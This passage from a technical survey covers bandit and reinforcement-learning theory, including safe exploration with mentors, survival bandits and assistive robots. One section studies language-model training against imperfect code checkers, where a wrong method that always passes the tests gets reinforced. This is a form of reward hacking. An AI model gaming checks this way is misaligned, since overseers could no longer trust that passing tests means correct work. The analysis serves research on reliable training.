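Deep Sea meets the conditions after a small change. Adding 0.01/N to the reward for every move makes all rewards non-negative and keeps the best total at 1. With 210 states and two actions, $S^2A$ is 88,200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the largest possible regret after about 95,000 episodes, while random play needs a million to find the reward once. With 50 rows, the bound drops below that level after a few million episodes, while random play would need about $10^{15}$. But the bound matches the one for contextual bandits only after $S^3A$ episodes, which is 18.5 million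 even for the 210-state grid.

The theorem compares the best algorithms for each problem, so it doesn't imply that an agent that is good at one will be good at the other. For example, UCB run separately in each square still fails on Deep Sea. Zhang and colleagues also count a whole episode as one sample, so an episode of 1,000 moves counts the same as a single pull. Their contextual bandit has as many contexts as the longer problem has states. An ordinary bandit has only one state, which makes its worst-case regret smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or about 14 for Deep Sea with 20 rows.

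Researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to their length. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) refuted this, though with an algorithm that takes exponential computing time. According to *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022), it was still unclear whether having many steps makes the worst case harder at all, but other researchers had already shown a difference for bounds that depend on the sizes of the gaps.

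### Rewards that change

In a standard bandit, old evidence is as good as new, but on a news site it goes out of date as readers lose interest in a story. Suppose 60% of visitors click headline A when they see it, and 40% click headline B. After a greedy agent has shown A 10,000 times, A's rate drops to 20% while B's stays at 40%. The agent has to show A another 10,000 times before A's average falls to 40%, and by then the site has lost about 2,000 clicks it would have got by showing B. UCB and Thompson sampling react sooner because they still test B occasionally, but they also give the outdated results full weight.

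One remedy is to move an arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The estimate for A then falls below 40% within about seven pulls. But it is never more accurate than an average of 19 rewards, which has a standard error of 0.11. In a bandit with fixed rewards, this agent will often confuse arms that are 0.2 apart and do worse than an agent that uses all its data. A fixed bandit favours agents that never discount old evidence, so its rankings can be wrong for a task where rewards change.

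Rewards can also depend on the agent's earlier choices. Suppose headline A attracts 80% of visitors if the site showed something else in the previous round and 30% if it showed A. Headline B always attracts 50%. Always showing A earns 0.3 per round and always showing B earns 0.5, but alternating earns 0.65. An agent that alternates would therefore have negative regret against the best single arm. A model can account for this by letting the expected reward depend on the previous pull, but the previous pull is then a state, and the agent has to plan. In other tasks, the effects of a choice last much longer or are permanent.

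### Rewards that are wrong

Averaging over many pulls reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose a news site wants people to read whole articles but rewards its agent for clicks. A misleading headline may attract the most clicks even though the fewest readers finish the article. UCB will settle on that headline and have low regret measured in clicks, and further rounds will only narrow its confidence interval for the headline's click rate.

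In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied this problem for agents with many states in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They proved that without some assumption about where the rewards are wrong, no agent can be sure of doing well. An agent may do better if other states also provide evidence about a state's true reward. This is impossible in a standard bandit, because the only evidence about an arm is the reward it gives.

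A bandit can still help to work out how many errors training can tolerate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses one to model the training of language models on tasks where a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. The arms are the model's different ways of solving a given task, some correct and some incorrect. The checker accepts a correct answer with one probability and an incorrect answer with another. The first probability minus the second, $J$, is the gap between correct and incorrect arms as the checker scores them.

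If $p$ is the share of incorrect answers, then for a common training method called GRPO and just two kinds of answer, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a $J$ of 0.6, so incorrect answers die out. If it accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, $J$ is −0.1 and they take over. With $J = 0$, training has no direction. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5, to write Python code. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

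They conclude that errors affect the speed of learning but not its outcome as long as $J$ is above zero, and estimate that training takes about twice as long at $J = 0.5$. Their equation gives a larger slowdown when the goal is high accuracy. If the checker misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.5. Reducing incorrect answers from 50% to 10% then takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, reducing them to 1% takes about five times as long, and reducing them to 0.01% takes more than forty times as long.

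The model also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any incorrect answer, but real tests tend to miss the same mistakes every time. Suppose a language model uses ten incorrect methods equally often, and the tests always accept one of them and always reject the other nine. If they accept 90% of correct answers, $J$ starts at 0.8, which looks safe. But the incorrect method that always passes gets more reward on average than any correct one, so training will tend to favour it. Once it makes up more than 90% of the incorrect answers, $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, but in that case the starting value of $J$ doesn't predict the result.

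### Do bandit scores carry over to other tasks?

Running the same agents in both kinds of task is the most direct way to see what a one-state test leaves out. Sasso and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 in bandits and in a five-by-five grid. With an explicit instruction to find the best arm, GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four in bandits. It did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling in two-armed bandits with gaps of at least 0.4, but not with a gap of 0.2.

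In the grid, all four models did well when they could see where the reward was. When the reward was hidden in a different square each episode, their performance dropped sharply. A path of 24 moves can cover all 25 squares, but the models kept returning to squares they had already searched. Telling them to use their record of visited squares helped but didn't solve the problem. A bandit doesn't test this kind of search, because the agent can pull any arm at any step.

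This shows that competence in bandits doesn't guarantee competence in a grid. But four models, released between 2022 and 2024, are too few to show how closely the two are related. Sasso and colleagues also had GPT-4o play Atari games, and it scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for a human player. However, they hadn't tested it in bandits, and it struggled mainly with control. It identified that it should fetch a key but couldn't time its jumps.

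Gurjar and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they varied how one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, chose its actions. Raising a language model's temperature, the usual way to make its output more varied, makes unlikely words more probable. Their method, DORA, has the model list several possible actions, scores them by the probability the model assigns to their wording, and draws one. The table shows results on the hard bandit over 500 rounds and in TextWorld, a set of text games in which the agent follows recipes by typing commands.

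| How the model chooses | Bandit: regret | Bandit: suffix failures | TextWorld: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 39.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 90.0 | 90% | 30.7% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% | 14.3% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0% | 0% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 0% | 44.7% |

The temperature settings ranked in the opposite order in TextWorld from their order in the bandit. Someone using the bandit to choose a temperature would have picked 1.5, which scored zero in TextWorld. This is probably because the bandit only requires the name of one of five buttons, which an agent can often give even when its wording is scrambled. TextWorld requires a whole command that the game can parse, and high temperatures produced more invalid and incoherent commands. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Mistral Small, and weaker for Qwen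 2.5.

DORA ranked first in both the bandit and the text games, but it used a different method in each to determine when to explore. In the bandit, it followed a fixed schedule that explored early and exploited later. This schedule worked much less well in the text games, where the need to explore arises unpredictably, such as when the agent is stuck. Gurjar and colleagues therefore let the model choose at each step whether to explore.

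A bandit test would miss the problem of an agent getting stuck repeating an action, since an agent that has found the best arm should keep choosing it. Across the TextWorld games, Llama without DORA repeated the same action in the same situation 612 times and reached a new situation within the next three steps in only three of those cases. With DORA, it repeated an action 185 times and reached a new situation in 36 cases.

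Even with better exploration, scores remained low in harder games. In AlfWorld, a set of 12 household tasks, Llama's score rose from 0 to 2.8%, or one solved task in 36 attempts. In Jericho, a collection of long adventure games written for people, it stayed at about 2%. Gurjar and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited reasoning.

Psychologists have a similar concern about tests of people. In *Exploration Beyond Bandits*, Franziska Brändle, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz argue for studying human exploration in richer tasks. In a game where players combine elements to make new ones, for instance, a new element is valuable because it allows further combinations, whereas pulling an arm in a bandit never gives the agent a new option.

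### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the single state and adds a second participant. A robot helps a person who doesn't yet know what they like, such as someone trying out ways to arrange a desk. In each round, the person suggests an arm to the robot, which pulls that arm or another one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

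If the person already knows the best arm and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can easily help by pulling whichever arm the person has suggested most often. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a person who suggests the better arm 90% of the time, Chan and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the robot's total expected regret, however long the run. The person alone would lose an average of 0.02 per round.

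The same robot can do lasting harm if the person is still learning. Suppose the person is greedy and the better arm starts with a few failures. The person suggests the other arm, the robot eventually pulls it every time, and neither ever gets new evidence about the better arm. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with a probability above zero, so average regret per round doesn't go to zero.

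A robot that takes into account that the person is still learning can prevent this, provided the person suggests the arm with the highest average reward more often than any other. Like Robbins's player with two coins, the robot sets aside some rounds for trying each arm, and these rounds become rarer over time. In the other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often.

Someone who learns badly alone can also be easy to help. Robbins's other player, who stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails, never stops making mistakes. But with 0/1 rewards, the robot can tell from this player's next suggestion whether the last pull succeeded. The robot therefore knows every reward and can run any bandit algorithm.

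Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist five simulated learners on four-armed bandits over 50 rounds. The table shows how much each learner's total reward changed with the robot's help.

| Learner | Robot with the right model of the learner | Robot that assumes the learner knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after success, switch after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
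| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy version of UCB | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The learner that switches after every failure gained the most from help. Its regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner, which used the Gittins index. The Gittins learner lost a little even with the right robot. The robot could have avoided this loss by copying every suggestion, so it comes from imperfect training. The robots that ignored learning did harm in four of the five cases.

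Chan and colleagues call the lack of states a significant limitation. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, is more critical in a later review, *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The project started with a more general problem that included small grids. After a conference rejected that version, the team narrowed it to bandits, which made the theory much easier. Chan now thinks that this removed most of what had made the idea interesting, and that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. But Chan attributes the lack of follow-up mainly to a broader problem: models in which a person and a machine act together proved too hard to apply to large systems.

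The bandit was enough to support the paper's central warning that ignoring a person's learning can do harm, because one example proves it. But all of the "people" in these experiments were algorithms, so researchers would have to observe how real people learn to estimate how often a real assistant would do such harm.

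## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

In a standard bandit, a bad pull doesn't change which arms are available later or their chances of reward. An agent can therefore safely test every arm, as long as it tests the bad ones less and less often. For example, on the hard bandit with 1,000 rounds, the Lai–Robbins formula gives 85 pulls of each worse arm.

Suppose each pull of one of those arms has a 1% chance of ending the run for good, as when a robot tries a route that may take it over a cliff. If we count that ending as a loss of 1, the expected losses from 85 pulls add up to 0.85, or less than a thousandth per round. But the chance of surviving all 85 pulls is $0.99^{85}$, or about 43%. If all four worse arms carry this risk, the formula gives 341 such pulls, and the chance of survival is 3%.

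The two measures diverge further in longer runs. The formula's number of pulls grows like $12.3\ln T$, so the loss per round goes to zero, but the chance of surviving one such arm also goes to zero, falling like $T^{-0.12}$. An agent can therefore have very low regret per round and still be almost certain to destroy itself eventually. The sum is misleading because, like the counts of harmful pulls described earlier, it is calculated as if the agent could carry on after each disaster.

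### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. In each round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, regret is

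$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t),$$

the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's.

In an ordinary bandit, total regret may grow as long as it grows more slowly than $T$. Here, total regret has to approach zero as the horizon gets longer. This is possible because the agent knows the horizon and can be more careful from the first round when more rounds lie ahead.

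The agent never sees the payoffs, since people can observe whether a disaster happened but rarely how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues make these answers useful for new inputs by assuming local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor recommended for a similar input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

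Even with this assumption, an agent can't be safe in general unless it keeps asking. Suppose there are a million rounds, two actions, $L=1$, and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If that range is split into 10,000 equal sections and a coin toss decides which action is safe in each, an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000.

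In this example, a wrong action causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average, because the assumption limits how bad a wrong action can be. The losses over the million rounds add up to about 11, which would be excellent in an ordinary bandit. But the agent's chance of survival is $e^{-11.25}$, or about one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

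### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The example is so hard because the mentor's policy has a separate, arbitrary answer for each section. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result if the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. A doctor who operates on every spot above a certain size follows such a policy, because the agent only has to learn the cutoff. The class must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension, which are two measures of how many arbitrary patterns of answers its policies can produce. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs are partly random, while a finite Littlestone dimension is enough even if an adversary chooses them.

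The algorithm has three parts:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one at random, with heavier policies more likely. The drawn policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose this same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
3. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks anyway and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the mentor.

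The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one is. With both in place, regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero as the horizon grows.

The similarity check depends on how the agent represents a situation. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would make the two cases look alike despite their different risks, and the agent might act without asking. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the full representation, but it needs a reliable measure of how far a new case is from earlier ones.

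### Getting stuck in a bad state

Avoiding catastrophe is the agent's only goal in that model. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards, as well as states that the agent may never be able to leave. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing tells the agent which is which before it chooses, and afterwards it cannot switch.

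Some definitions of regret would hide this mistake because they compare the agent's choices with the best ones available in the states it has reached. An agent in Hell has no further regret, since all its remaining options are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the reward is 1 per round in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$.

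Their proof builds the algorithm in stages. They start with a learner that sees the right answer in every round, convert it into one that sees only the answers it asks for, and add the check for unfamiliar situations. In the last stage, they keep the same algorithm and show that its regret in the problem with permanent states is at most $T+1$ times the summed regret in the catastrophe problem. Intuitively, a wrong action may put the agent on a worse path than the mentor's for up to the whole run, but the total chance of such a departure is small. Since the summed regret in the catastrophe problem goes to zero, regret per round in the problem with permanent states does too.

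Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many states, but the agent may have to ask many questions. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the proven upper bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows what this means, ignoring constants.

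| Numbers describing a state | Share of questions in a million rounds | Horizon needed for a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand rounds |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

With ten numbers, the guarantee still allows the agent to ask the mentor for help in 500,000 of a million rounds. These are upper limits, so an agent might need far less help in practice, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could reduce the number of questions. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It also relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has achieved, and an agent that missed one would act alone when it should ask for help.

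### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to agents that explore without help. The paper calls an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still get. In a simple two-armed bandit, this means that the agent eventually pulls the better arm almost all the time. The requirement is weaker than low regret because past mistakes don't count against the agent, so an agent stuck in Hell satisfies it because no better reward is still available.

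Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries that course once more, and then gives maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second one, it keeps passing up maximum reward and is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
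4. So an asymptotically optimal agent must try the course of action infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to keep earning close to the maximum reward forever. If it did, the agent might have nothing more to gain and could safely stop exploring. The proof also assumes that the dangerous opportunity keeps coming back in a form the agent could recognise. If the opportunity stops coming back, the agent may survive, but Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

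The word "incapacitated" makes the result sound worse than it sometimes is. An agent also counts as incapacitated if its operators have permanently removed every fatal option, which may be just what they want. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the disaster could come long after the agent's useful life. But it does rule out a universal guarantee of eventual success for an agent that always has a way to destroy itself.

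An agent can avoid this fate if it gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown time. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that the switch never comes, and it discounts rewards by a further 10% each round. Testing the second action at the start is worthwhile because there is a 25% chance that it already pays 1. If the agent tests it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the switch will never come. Another test would then lower its expected reward, so it stops testing.

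If the switch does come later, this agent will never find out. A bandit test would record this as a suffix failure, but giving up on an arm for good may be the right decision when that arm can be fatal.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control goes to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, where entering a trap gives a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. The test favours Mentee, because the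 other agents lacked the mentor's knowledge of the traps. The design also makes only exploration safe, so Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own.

### Bandits that can end

A bandit can include some irreversibility if a run can end early. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the agent a starting budget $B$ and adds each reward to it. In the paper's main version, every reward is −1, 0 or 1, and play stops as soon as the budget reaches zero. This setup could represent an investor with limited money, or a drug trial that an ethics committee will stop after too many bad outcomes.

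If the agent always pulls the same arm, its chance of ruin in an endless run is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{P(-1)}{P(+1)}\right)^{B}\right),$$

where $P(-1)$ and $P(+1)$ are that arm's chances of losing and gaining a point. The table applies this to the three arms in their main simulation, which had a budget of 9.

| Arm | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +1 | Mean reward | Ruin if always pulled |
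|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

Always pulling arm 1 gives zero regret in the usual sense. Over 20,000 rounds it earns about 1,730 on average, because 13% of runs end early. An agent that knew the arms could earn about 1,970 by pulling arm 2 until its budget reached 30 and then switching to arm 1, even though the early pulls would add about 20 to its ordinary regret.

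An agent that doesn't know the arms' rewards has to learn them while its budget is smallest. Riou and colleagues prove that for any agent, there is such a bandit on which another agent earns more by an amount proportional to the horizon. Because no agent is best on all of these bandits, they look for agents that no rival can beat on one without doing worse on another.

One safe approach is to divide the budget equally among the arms and stop pulling an arm once it has lost its share. The run then ends only if every arm loses its share. With three points for each arm, the chance of this is $0.8^3 \times 0.5^3 \times 1$, or 6.4%. Riou and colleagues prove that any agent with a lower chance of ruin than this method on some bandits must have a higher chance on others.

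The drawback is that arm 1, the best one, loses its three points in about half of runs, and the agent then abandons it even if the agent's budget has since grown large. The final algorithm solves this by restarting with larger shares whenever the budget passes a new milestone, so the agent explores cautiously while its budget is small and more freely as it grows.

In 200 simulated runs each, Thompson sampling lost its whole budget in 30% and UCB in 10%. Four versions of the budget-sharing method lost theirs in 4.5% to 8%. The theoretical rate for all four is close to 6.4%, so the differences between them are probably due to chance. With so few runs, UCB's rate isn't clearly worse than theirs, but Thompson sampling's is. An algorithm that does very well on the hard bandit can therefore be a poor choice when losses can end the run.

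Two other papers suggest how to report such tests. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) records the share of runs that have survived to each round, along with the budget. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) combines reward and ruin in a single objective, with a setting for how strongly the agent should avoid ruin. The experimenter must therefore decide in advance how much extra reward would justify a higher risk, whereas reporting survival and budget separately leaves that judgment to readers.

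Strictly speaking, a survival bandit is slightly more than a one-state problem, because the budget is a state. Its irreversibility is also mild. Each pull reduces the budget by at most one point, and the agent can always observe how close it is to ruin, whereas a robot at the edge of a cliff may get no such warning.

### When there is nobody to ask

These methods avoid disaster by relying on a mentor, a safe default or a budget that can absorb some losses, but a real task may have none of these. Riou and colleagues reject the conservative bandits' assumption of a harmless arm because most of the situations they have in mind don't have one. Their agent works without help, but some risk of ruin remains.

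Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". This is reasonable for a surgical robot that a hospital can decline to buy, but less helpful when doing nothing is also dangerous. The newborns in the ECMO trial would probably have died without a new treatment, so their doctors had no safe default.

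Even a very good mentor may not be safe enough over a long run. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. An agent with almost no regret would have about the same chance. The theory also assumes that the mentor has an answer for every input, but a situation that is new to the agent may also be new to the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues require less of the mentor, which doesn't have to be an expert. It could be an older program that people trust to be safe but would like to improve on. It also doesn't have to recognise every danger, because some deadly sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that it would never carry them out. Plaut and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can outperform its mentor in the long run. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance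 of taking the best one, but it doesn't have to know which one is best.

Without a mentor, an agent might still learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, but they leave this kind of learning to future work. Cohen and colleagues compare it to childhood, when parents try to keep the surroundings safe enough that a child may break an arm but not its neck. The child must eventually judge alone which untried actions are too dangerous, and its minor accidents help it do so only if fatal accidents resemble them.
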